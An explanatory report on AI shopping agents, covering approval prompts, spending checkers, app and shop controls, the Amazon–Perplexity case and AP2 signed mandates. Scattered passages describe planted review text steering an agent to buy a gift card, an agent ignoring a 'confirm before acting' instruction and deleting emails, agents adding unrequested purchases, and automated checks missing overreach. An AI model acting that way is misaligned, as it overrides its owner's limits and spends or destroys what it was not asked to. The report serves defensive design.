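The agent could also get around the rule by using a card saved in the browser, so the checker needs to hold the only key or payment token that the agent can use. For a self-run agent, the checker would be safer on the owner's phone than on the computer that runs the agent. An attacker who took over the computer could propose any purchase but would still need the phone to approve it.

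Someone would have to maintain this code. The family can choose the spending limits, but it can't be expected to update the code whenever a shop changes its functions or redesigns its checkout. App developers can maintain the code for their own apps, but they can't see what the agent spends elsewhere. An open-source project could support many shops, though probably only those with functions or a stable checkout page.

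Apple and Google are better placed, because they already control permissions and update phones remotely. Developers have asked Apple for something close to a general checker. The forum post *pre-action policy hook before multi-step App Intent / Siri AI perform()* proposes that the system examine each action and its inputs, then allow it, warn the user, ask for confirmation or refuse. *Pre-Effectuation Execution Finality for Siri and App Intents* proposes separate permissions for starting an action and for letting it take effect, so Siri could prepare a payment but not complete it. Apple has not announced either feature.

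## Do approval prompts protect the user?

Most consumer agents that can shop, including Gemini, leave the final decision to a person. An approval prompt protects the user only if the agent can't continue without an answer and the user notices when an order is wrong. The second condition is harder to meet. The first has to be enforced in code, because an agent may ignore an instruction to wait. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox.

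### What a person can judge

With separate approval, the agent prepares one order and the user confirms it. If the prompt shows the shop, items, quantities and total, the user can check these. An attentive user would catch the misread coffee order but wouldn't know that the agent had passed over a better-value product, because the prompt shows only the one it picked.

Many approval prompts give the user little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, describes some that contain only the question "Allow this action?" and many that show a raw command on a single line.

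With an approval threshold, the agent asks the user only about orders above a set amount, such as $50. The user can still judge large orders but never sees the small ones. This is safe only if the small orders are harmless when added together.

With advance approval, the user approves conditions for future orders, such as groceries from one shop at up to $80 an order. AP2 supports this through a trusted surface, a screen that the AI model doesn't control. The user can judge whether the conditions sound sensible but has to imagine the orders that might meet them. Few people approving a weekly vegetable order will consider that it could also be placed while they are on holiday.

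An agent can also ask the user to approve a plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a browser agent that lists its approach and the websites it intends to use, then works within that plan. A shopping plan might be to compare three grocers and reorder last week's list from the cheapest. The user could correct a misunderstanding before the agent fills a basket. As of August 2026, though, the guide prohibited Claude from making purchases in any mode.

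### The in-app purchase cases

The closest precedent for agents' purchases is children's purchases in games. In the early 2010s, games on phones and tablets sold virtual coins and acorns for real money, and the app store charged the parent's account. A child could spend money on a device that already had the owner's payment details, much as an agent can now. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, acted against Apple, Google and Amazon over these charges.

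Apple required a password to approve a purchase. According to the FTC's complaint, Apple didn't tell parents that entering it also allowed unlimited further purchases for 15 minutes. In some prompts, Apple didn't explain that the password would complete a purchase at all. One customer reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game "Tap Pet Hotel".

Google at first required no password for in-app purchases. In 2012 it added a password prompt, but the FTC alleged that the prompt contained no information about the charge, and that Google didn't tell users that entering the password allowed further charges without it for 30 minutes.

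Amazon introduced in-app charges in November 2011 without requiring a password, and by December its employees were calling the situation a "near house on fire", according to the FTC complaint. In March 2012, Amazon began requiring a password for any single charge over $20, but children could still make unlimited purchases below that threshold. In 2013 it began asking for passwords more often, though entering one often allowed further purchases without a password for 15 minutes to an hour. Amazon fixed the design on its newer devices in June 2014, shortly before the FTC voted to sue.

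Apple and Google settled, with Apple agreeing to refund at least $32.5 million and Google at least $19 million. Both had to get customers' express, informed consent before charging them and let them withdraw consent to future charges at any time. The final FTC order also required Apple to tell everyone who had paid in-app charges how to claim a refund for a child's unauthorised purchases.

Amazon went to court and in 2016 lost on the main question, whether its billing was unfair. It had argued that it refunded liberally and that customers preferred a seamless experience. In passages the FTC quotes, the court replied that many customers probably never knew they had bought anything, and that time spent seeking a refund was a further injury. It also found that asking for consent was compatible with a smooth experience. But the court denied the FTC's request for an injunction. Amazon began offering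 refunds in 2017, and the FTC said more than $70 million in charges were potentially eligible.

An agent's designers could easily repeat these mistakes. An "always allow" button for a shop would work like a password window that never closes, and a $50 threshold would let smaller purchases through without approval, as Amazon's $20 one did. The legal comparison is looser, because the parents had not authorised the children to spend, whereas an agent's owner has given it some authority. The FTC's broader advice to businesses, not to assume that people understand a new way of paying, also applies to agents.

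### How closely people read prompts

People were ignoring permission requests long before AI agents. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, so the user could cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

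The most detailed recent figures are for coding agents, which may ask for approval hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its coding agent's permission prompts, up from 93% in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the commands that need approval are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

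Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for the checker, and the testers had none of their own work at risk. But the stakes were equally low throughout each session, so they don't explain why testers refused less often later.

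Users reject 39% of plans. Some probably just want a different approach, but they must have read the plan to ask for one. Plans also come up less often than prompts to approve commands, and they are easier to understand.

Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. Because the study covers only cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often prompts work.

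Even people who check carefully can miss a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its output, but not in the way that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

The 13.6% figure is probably too pessimistic for shopping, because a grocery order is much easier to read than a software command and a family might get only a dozen prompts a month. The silent defects may be a closer comparison, because a misread grocery order can look ordinary.

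### Unrequested purchases

Yan tested 113 US adults from outside the software industry, a group more like the members of a household. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including email and a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants either were asked to approve every action, saw only the actions an AI reviewer referred to them, or set rules in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for broad categories such as spending money. The table shows how often people approved the unrequested actions when prompted.

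| Unrequested action | Approving every action | With an AI reviewer | With rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules settled very little in advance, because 81% of them were "ask", which only postpones the decision. For spending money, 31 of 35 people chose "ask". People with rules then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan can't explain why their approval rate was the highest. The comparison is also imperfect, since they saw prompts only in categories they had set to "ask".

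The AI reviewer's results suggest that showing people fewer prompts may not be enough. The reviewer referred ten actions to people, including all seven unrequested ones, and people still approved 46% of the prompts for those seven. The 46% isn't an error rate, because some people may have thought the insurance was a good idea, and nobody was spending real money. The prompts described each action neutrally. Adding "You didn't ask for this" might have made people more careful, but Yan didn't test that.

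Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a company can't use that feeling as evidence that its prompts work.

Supervision did help in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested 22 people on websites with manipulative designs. Each person did half the tasks alone and, for the other half, watched a recording of OpenAI's agent Operator that they could pause or skip. They avoided the harm from a pre-ticked box 80% of the time with Operator, compared with 33% alone, partly because Operator had stopped to ask for confirmation in that task. When a site disguised important information, people still missed it two-thirds of the time. They concentrated on the agent's actions and became less aware of manipulation. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, and those supervising saw far more of the agent's work than a purchase prompt would show.

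### Fewer prompts

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, requires approval for every purchase. Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that an agent with this restriction is just "a faster checkout button". If someone has to approve every carton of milk, they no longer have to go through the app to order it, but they are still interrupted each time.

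The usual reply is to reserve approval for purchases that are expensive, hard to reverse or unusual. Wagman similarly suggests conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. That would suit a grocery order the shop hasn't packed yet, but a nonrefundable flight should require the user's approval.

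A spending threshold is simpler, but its effect depends on the amount. Suppose the household's agent spends the $200 budget on 12 orders in a normal month: eight for $9, three for $24 and one for $56. The last column shows what happens if the agent develops the fault described earlier and orders a $38 box of nappies every day.

| When the agent asks | Prompts in a normal month | Spending without a prompt | Daily nappy orders |
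|---|---|---|---|
| Every order | 12 | $0 | Asks about every box |
| Orders over $20 | 4 | $72 | Asks about every box |
| Orders over $50 | 1 | $144 | Never asks |
| Orders over $50, or when spending since the last approval would pass $50 | At most 3 | At most $50 between approvals | Asks by the second box |

Raising the threshold from $20 to $50 removes three prompts but doubles the spending that nobody reviews. The rule in the last row prevents most of that increase. It adds at most two prompts, because the 11 smaller orders total $144 and each extra prompt accounts for more than $50 of that. However, someone has to keep a running total.

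Neither threshold would catch a cheap order from an unfamiliar shop, so the agent should also ask before placing one, however well it has performed. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, expects people to give agents more authority after repeated successful purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026). That is reasonable for routine orders, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. Fifty correct milk orders are also weak evidence of how an agent will handle planted text on a new site.

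Automated checks could replace some prompts. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make these checks the default for new sessions in most Claude apps. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that a separate check compares each action with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. This might stop an agent from buying travel insurance that the user didn't request.

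The misread coffee order would be harder to catch. In an earlier Anthropic test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the company's coding agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. "Two of the usual coffee" leaves similar room for error about what the user agreed to. Anthropic's guide advises people to stay close and review what Claude does when money is involved.

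### Shared devices and people who need help

A prompt also has to reach the right person. In the in-app purchase cases, a parent could type the password and hand the tablet back to a child, who could then buy things for 15 minutes without it. A kitchen speaker that accepts a spoken "yes" would be worse, because a child wouldn't need the parent. Sending the prompt to the cardholder's phone avoids both problems if each approval covers only one order.

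For an older child, a small allowance may work better than constant prompts. The child could spend $15 a month at shops the parent has chosen, and the agent would ask the parent about anything else. The parent would then review a few unusual requests instead of every small purchase.

Prompts are least useful to people who have trouble judging a purchase. A man with early dementia who uses an agent to buy groceries might approve the same order three times in a week because it looks reasonable each time. The studies of prompts offer little guidance about such users. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, for example, the participants' average age was 31, and all but one had a university degree.

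He could have the agent send some prompts to his daughter. If she had to approve everything, she would see all his shopping and could refuse things he has every right to buy. It might be better if the agent bought his usual groceries without her approval and asked her only about repeat orders, new shops and anything over $60. Ideally, he would agree to these rules while he still understands them, and he should be able to see what she refuses.

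Someone who struggles with impulse buying may understand an approval prompt perfectly and approve the purchase anyway. A delay could help, such as a 24-hour wait before a higher spending limit takes effect. The bank or the shop would have to enforce the delay, because a person who controls the device could switch off a delay set there.

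## What can apps and shops enforce?

A shop knows what is in the basket and what the family ordered last month, and the agent can't change the shop's rules. But the shop can apply special rules to agents only if it can tell that an agent is ordering. In December 2025, a new phone in China made agents very difficult to detect, and several of the country's biggest apps blocked the phone's agent.

### The Doubao phone

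The phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153 on December 1, 2025, with the Doubao Mobile Assistant, an agent from TikTok's owner ByteDance, built into its system software. The device became known as the Doubao phone. The phone cost 3,499 yuan (about $495) and at first went only to developers and people in the industry, according to Lv, Li and Zheng in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. When asked aloud, the agent could switch between apps to place orders, manage bookings and reply to messages.

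The agent could operate those apps without their cooperation because ZTE had given it INJECT_EVENTS, an Android permission that phone makers normally reserve for their own system components. A program with this permission can send taps to any app, which receives them as if the user had touched the screen. The agent could also read the screen and press almost any button the phone's owner could, whether or not the app had offered that action to agents.

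*China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that banks couldn't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users to disable the agent before continuing, so the banks could apparently detect that it was switched on. WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app, logged some users out with a message about an abnormal login environment. WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that its existing security checks had probably reacted to the phone. The shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay also blocked the agent.

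These were blunt responses, but the apps had few alternatives. Unless an app can tell which taps come from an agent, it can't let the agent fill a basket but block it from paying.

Doubao's team confirmed that the agent used INJECT_EVENTS but denied any hacking. It said that users had to authorise the agent first, that the agent left payments and identity checks to them, and that ByteDance did not store screen content in the cloud for training. Within days, however, ByteDance stopped the agent from operating WeChat and restricted its use in financial apps and some games. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at SMU in Singapore, was surprised that the dispute became a full blockade so fast and that ZTE had granted such access without the app developers' consent.

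ByteDance kept pursuing the idea and, according to Sacks, was exploring partnerships with Lenovo, Vivo and other device makers by March 2026. No rule prevented those device makers from giving an agent the same permission.

The apps had good security reasons to object. Anyone who tricked the agent with planted text could have misused its access to every app on the phone. One user found that their bank balance was visible on other devices logged in to Doubao. An industry expert whom Sacks cites said the phone sent screen images to the cloud for processing but did not store them there. Friends whose messages were on the screen had not agreed to that, even if the phone's owner had.

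The apps also had money at stake. Varakantham warns that agents threaten apps' advertising income, because people spend less time in the apps. ByteDance competes with Taobao for shoppers through its app Douyin, and one proposal in China would bar ByteDance's Doubao agent from steering users to Douyin. Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the security company Knownsec, described the wider contest as a struggle over private data.

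Either security concerns or competition would have led to a block, so we can't tell from the blocks alone which mattered more. The banks' involvement supports the security explanation, because they don't compete with ByteDance for shoppers. For the other apps, a better test is whether they offer agents safer access. Alipay has opened a portal through which agents can order food and use financial services, but only inside its app. This is safer than simulated taps, and it also keeps customers in Alipay. Agents don't have to start with simulated taps. The one on Samsung's Galaxy S26 mainly uses access that leading apps have granted, although Samsung is developing screen control as a fallback.

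### What a shop can check

A shop that admits agents has four things to establish about each order. The table shows what it can use.

| Question | What the shop can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is an agent placing the order? | A signature on the request, or a function call from a system assistant | An agent in the customer's own browser can look like the customer |
| Whose agent is it? | The owner of the signing key and the customer's account | A valid key doesn't prove that the customer asked for this order |
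| What may it do? | Permissions stored in the customer's account | They cover only this shop |
| Does this order need fresh confirmation? | The basket, total, address and past orders | The shop doesn't know why the customer wants the items |

The shop's biggest advantage is in deciding which orders need confirmation. It could ask about an unusual size, a new address or a second box of nappies in two days. It could also ask about every gift card, which would catch the $50 card that an attacker, using a planted review, told the agent to buy. The shop should send the question to the customer through its own app, since an agent that can read and tap the screen might answer it.

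### How an agent identifies itself

Every browser sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser, with each request. A shop can ask agents to put their own names there, but any program can send any name. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, uses a signature instead. Suppose an agent that runs on its provider's servers wants to open the grocer's website:

1. The provider has already created a signing key and published the matching public key at a standard address on its own website.
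2. The provider's software signs the grocer's domain name, the current time and an expiry time. It sends the signature with the request and indicates where to find the public key.
3. The grocer, or a company that filters its web traffic, fetches the public key and verifies the signature. It rejects a signature that has expired or that names a different website.
4. The grocer looks up its own rules for that provider and decides whether the agent may browse, order or do neither.

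This identifies the provider, but the grocer still has to decide whether to trust it. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025 and built on the same kind of signature, Visa vets agents and lists their keys. The agent also signs the specific page's address, a single-use number, and a label for whether it is browsing or paying, so an attacker who copies a signed browsing request can't reuse it to make a payment. The agent can attach signed customer details too, which let the shop match the order to an existing account.

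Neither system checks the agent's judgement, so a request to add the planted gift card would still have a valid signature.

Signing requests is also harder when the agent runs on the customer's computer. A provider can guard a key on its servers, but it can't safely copy that key to customers' computers, where anyone could extract it. Each device would need its own key, or the agent would have to ask the provider's server to sign every request.

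### Agents with no known provider

A self-run agent has no company to vouch for it. Its owner could create a key and publish it on a personal website, as Web Bot Auth permits. The grocer could then recognise the agent on its next visit, but would not know whether the agent is safe or who is accountable for it. The agent also couldn't get onto a list like Visa's unless somebody applied on its behalf and passed the vetting.

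The customer is a better person to vouch for the agent. The customer could log in to the grocer's website, register the agent's public key and choose what the agent may do. The grocer would then accept orders within those limits if they were signed with the matching private key, and charge them to the customer's existing account. It wouldn't need to know who wrote the software. Like a spending checker, the private key would be safer on the customer's phone than on the computer that runs the agent.

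An owner might not bother to have their agent identify itself. An agent that uses the owner's logged-in browser usually appears to be the owner, and identifying itself would make it easy for the shop to block. Shops that want agents to identify themselves therefore have to offer something in return.

### Walmart's Agent Profiles

Walmart offers agents a faster way to shop. On October 21, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced Agent Profiles, an Agent Gateway and new terms for AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026), a customer registers each agent as a separate profile in their Walmart account, which Walmart compared to adding an authorised user to a credit card. Walmart planned to launch the profiles within a month.

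By default, Walmart requires the customer to approve every order. EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reports that customers can set a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, but that Walmart may still ask them to confirm an order within it. With a $100 limit, for example, Walmart could still ask the customer to confirm the $64 order for one-kilogram coffee bags. The agent can't see card details or change the payment method. If it buys the wrong thing, the customer can use Walmart's ordinary returns process.

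The Gateway connects agents directly to Walmart's systems, so they don't have to navigate a website built for people, which Walmart says can be slow and error-prone for agents. An agent may be able to find a customer's familiar items without seeing the rest of their shopping history. This could help an agent order "the usual coffee", because Walmart knows which bag the family normally buys.

KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's agent Muse among the assistants the Gateway is meant for. The Gateway opened as an invitation-only test for companies and developers, so the owner of an OpenClaw agent is unlikely to get an early invitation. Agent Profiles would help that owner more if Walmart let customers register agents not backed by a company.

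Each customer can revoke an agent's access to the shop at any time and see its purchases there separately from their own, in a history the agent can't edit. But the shop's spending limits may not keep a household within its budget. Two agents with limits of $200 each could together spend $400 at Walmart, and those limits wouldn't count $60 spent at another grocer. If a limit applies to each order instead of each month, it also won't stop repeated small purchases.

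According to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, said the company will admit only agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for. Home Depot was discussing with Meta how Muse should do this. Many shops first need to make their product data readable by agents, since only 15% of merchants in a PYMNTS survey had done so.

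### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon, the largest online retailer in the US, has tried to keep outside agents off its site. Its longest dispute is with Perplexity, an AI company whose browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop. Comet runs on the customer's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for what to do on the page.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

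The courts disagreed about whether the customer's permission was enough. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of password-protected parts of Amazon while the case continued. She wrote that there was strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

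On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges reasoned that the customer's browser communicates with Amazon's computers and Perplexity's servers do not. They concluded that the customer accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that no tool, however advanced, can be the one gaining access. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose customers to criminal liability.

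Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). This could matter because the August ruling depended on how those servers work.

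The ruling concerns only the hacking laws and doesn't require Amazon to let anyone shop by agent. Its reasoning would probably also cover an OpenClaw agent that shops through a browser on its owner's computer. An agent whose browser runs on its provider's servers is in a weaker position, because the provider's computers do contact the shop. Amazon may also have a contract claim, even where it has no hacking claim, because customers have agreed to its conditions of use. If the customer runs the agent, the customer is the obvious target for that claim.

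### May a shop refuse a customer's agent?

Amazon also blocked Muse on September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the places Muse could shop. Amazon argues that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses Amazon's personalised pages. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which are kept in secure storage.

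The first two complaints are reasonable, if accurate, and Meta could fix both. Muse could sign its requests, and a system like Walmart's could give it limited access to an account without needing the customer's password. The third complaint is at least partly commercial. Personalised pages may help a customer find the right product, but they also let Amazon influence what the customer buys.

The competition objection is that Amazon blocks other companies' agents while promoting its own, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me. It has also moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI. Customers who want an agent's help on Amazon are then left with the seller's own. It could favour products that earn Amazon more, and Amazon has little reason to have it mention that the same coffee is $5 cheaper elsewhere.

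Amazon's defenders can reply that shops have always chosen their business partners, and that customers who dislike the choice can go to Walmart. This argument is fair where several shops sell the same groceries, but much weaker for WeChat, which people in China can hardly avoid using.

Others object on behalf of the user. People can send a friend to the shop, so it is not obvious why they shouldn't send software. Someone who can't easily use a touchscreen may need an agent to shop at all. Judge Milan Smith wrote in the Ninth Circuit's opinion that an injunction against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the hacking laws.

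But customers can accept risks only for themselves. A faulty agent can also expose other people's messages, copy a shop's data or place thousands of orders that the shop then has to take back. Shops refuse agents on such grounds, and so do several large US banks, which stop outside agents from moving customers' money, according to Cross (2026) in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*.

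One compromise is dual authorisation, which requires both the user and the app to agree. On the day the Doubao phone launched, a Chinese industry committee moved towards this with guidelines against agents that bypass an app's checks by imitating its user. Dual authorisation protects customers only if a rival's agent could meet the app's conditions. Home Depot's condition qualifies if the company applies it equally to every agent. A ban on all outside agents excludes rivals whatever they do, and a shop doesn't need one to stop a suspicious order, because it can refuse the order.

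Apps, shops and agent companies may settle some of these disputes with payment deals before the courts rule. Varakantham suggests that apps could charge agents for access or share revenue with them, and in another PYMNTS survey, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on agents' sales. Commissions would give agent companies a reason to favour the shops that pay most. Self-run agents would be left out, because they have no company to negotiate a deal. If shops admit only agents with deals, people who run their own will keep sending them through an ordinary browser, where the shop mistakes them for human customers and doesn't apply its limits for agents.

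## How does a signed mandate carry a spending limit?

When an agent shops through an ordinary browser, neither the shop nor the wallet can tell what the agent's owner has allowed. A mandate gives them this information in a signed form they can check. For example, it might allow the agent to buy one pair of shoes from one shop for up to $200. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, is an open specification for such mandates. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* covers version 0.2.

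### Treating the agent as an attacker

AP2's designers assume that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so they treat every AI model and agent as a potential attacker, including the user's own shopping agent. The spending limit has to hold even if the agent is trying to break it, so nobody has to establish whether the model is well behaved. Every check must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input.

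The specification divides the work among five roles.

| Role | Who might play it | What it does | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Gemini or OpenClaw | Finds products, drafts the mandates, places the order | Nothing that the others rely on |
| Trusted surface | A wallet app on the phone | Shows the draft to the user and creates the signed mandate | That the user has agreed |
| Credential provider | A digital wallet | Releases the payment token | The payment mandate: signatures, amount, payee, expiry |
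| Merchant | The grocer | Signs a statement of the basket and price, fills the order | The checkout mandate: signatures, items, shop, expiry |
| Merchant payment processor | The company that handles the grocer's card payments | Takes the payment | That the token is for this basket |

The trusted surface is the only role that must never involve an AI model. If a model wrote the text on the approval screen, planted instructions could change what the user reads before signing.

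One company can play several or all of the roles. This makes AP2 easier to launch but removes some of the protection, because a company that supplies the agent, the approval screen and the wallet is mostly checking its own work.

### From an open mandate to a closed one

AP2 splits each purchase between two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, and to whom, and goes to the credential provider, the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network. The credential provider therefore doesn't need to know that the family bought coffee. The shop also doesn't need to know the family's spending limit before setting its price, which matters because a shop that knew an agent could spend $200 would have a reason to charge that much.

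If the user is present, they see the finished basket and sign closed mandates for exactly that purchase. If they want the agent to buy something later, such as a pair of shoes when the price drops, they sign open mandates, which contain only conditions. The agent closes the mandates once it finds a purchase that meets those conditions.

The agent has its own signing key, and the open mandate contains the matching public key. Closing the mandate requires the agent's private key, so someone who finds a copy of the mandate cannot use it without that key.

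The rest depends on hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data changes the code. A purchase in the user's absence goes like this:

1. The agent drafts the conditions and sends them to the trusted surface. The owner reads them there and approves them with a fingerprint or passcode.
2. The trusted surface creates an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. The payment mandate includes a hash of the checkout mandate, which ties the two together.
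3. The agent fills a basket. The shop signs a statement of the items and the price and sends it to the agent.
4. The agent writes a closed version of each mandate and signs both with its own key. Each includes a hash of the shop's statement and a hash of the open mandate it came from.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and releases a token for this purchase.
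6. The agent sends the token to the shop with the open and closed checkout mandates. The shop checks that the basket hasn't changed and that it meets the owner's conditions.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to that basket and takes the payment.

If someone intercepts the approval for a $16 bag of coffee and tries to use it for a $66 basket, the processor refuses because the two purchases have different hashes.

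AP2 leaves protection of the agent's key to developers. The documentation suggests that the model should only be able to request a signature, while ordinary code verifies the closed mandate before signing it. This takes some care with OpenClaw, which might read the key from a file. An agent that did so still could not violate the owner's conditions on any one purchase, though it might try to use the same mandate twice.

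The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt, which records success or an error and includes a hash of the closed mandate. Receipts could prevent duplicate orders after a confirmation page fails to load. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. Because the agent might be compromised, AP2 requires developers to protect the receipts from the agent's model. The receipts and mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute.

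### The $199 shoe

AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives an example in which an agent may spend up to 20,000 cents ($200) at a shop called Demo Merchant. The matching checkout mandate allows one item, a gold limited-edition sneaker. Both expire after an hour. Thirteen seconds after the user approves, the agent signs a closed payment mandate for 19,900 cents.

The credential provider confirms that the amount is in US dollars and is between 0 and 20,000 cents, that Demo Merchant is on the list of payees, and that the hour hasn't passed. It then releases the token. The table shows what would happen if the purchase were different.

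| Change | Check that fails | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The same shoe now costs 21,000 cents | Amount range: 21,000 is above 20,000 | Credential provider |
| The agent picks a different shoe for 19,900 cents | Line items: the product isn't in the mandate | Shop |
| Another shop sells the shoe for 19,900 cents | Allowed payees, and allowed merchants | Credential provider, and the shop itself |
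| The agent orders after 61 minutes | Expiry | Credential provider |
| The mandate contains a condition that the software doesn't recognise | AP2 counts any unknown condition as failed | Whoever receives that mandate |

The cap applies to the final payment, so delivery costing more than $1 would also sink the order.

The two payee checks are useful because a dishonest shop might not enforce a condition against itself. A compromised agent might also put Demo Merchant's name on the payment mandate and then use the token at another shop. The credential provider wouldn't notice, because it receives only the hash of the basket. To prevent this, the token itself has to be restricted to Demo Merchant.

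The rule about items is stricter than a list of approved products. In another of AP2's examples, the user allows one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. The shop's software has to match every item in the basket with a line in the mandate, and every line with an item, using each item and line only once. A basket with red shoes and socks passes. A basket with red shoes and blue shoes fails because the second pair has no line and the sock line has no item. Red shoes alone also fail because the sock line is unmatched.

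For larger baskets, AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation of how much can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity. Each line in the mandate can send its quantity only to products it accepts, and each product can receive only the quantity in the basket. The basket passes if

maximum flow = total quantity in the mandate = total quantity in the basket

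This would catch the $50 gift card that a planted review told the agent to add, because the mandate doesn't list the card. But the agent drafting the mandate for the owner has to list each acceptable product by its identifier. That is practical for shoes or the usual coffee, but not for a weekly shop of 30 items with substitutions. Many families would probably approve anything from one grocer for up to $80 instead, which would let the gift card through again.

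Developers can invent new conditions, such as "no deliveries while we're away", but a shop whose software doesn't understand a condition must refuse the purchase rather than ignore the condition. This is the safe choice, but it means that a new condition blocks purchases until shops and wallets support it. AP2 softens this a little by letting the shop return an error called unresolved_constraint, after which the user can approve the finished basket directly. A shoe that costs too much would more likely produce the error invalid_mandate, which is final.

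The agent receives another error, mandates_not_supported, if the shop doesn't accept mandates at all. The purchase can then go through an ordinary checkout, with the user supposed to take over. But an agent with access to a saved card could continue without the user and without any of these limits.

### Cents and dollars

AP2 defines the amount range in cents, but the example beside that definition has a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00, which are clearly dollars. The entry for the budget condition, which caps total spending over several purchases, doesn't specify a unit, and its example is 1000.00. In the shoe example, the price is 199.0 in the readable copy of the shop's statement but 19900 in the encoded copy.

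The mixture may be left over from version 0.1, since a sample message in AP2's *A2A Extension* gives a payment of $120 as 120.0. The current documentation for version 0.2 still contains that message.

Two companies that read the documentation differently could interpret the same spending limit as amounts that differ by a factor of 100. Suppose a developer copies the format of the amount example and writes an $80 cap as 80.00. A credential provider that follows the definition reads this as 80 cents, or rejects it because it expects a whole number. In either case, the agent can't buy anything, and somebody fixes the bug.

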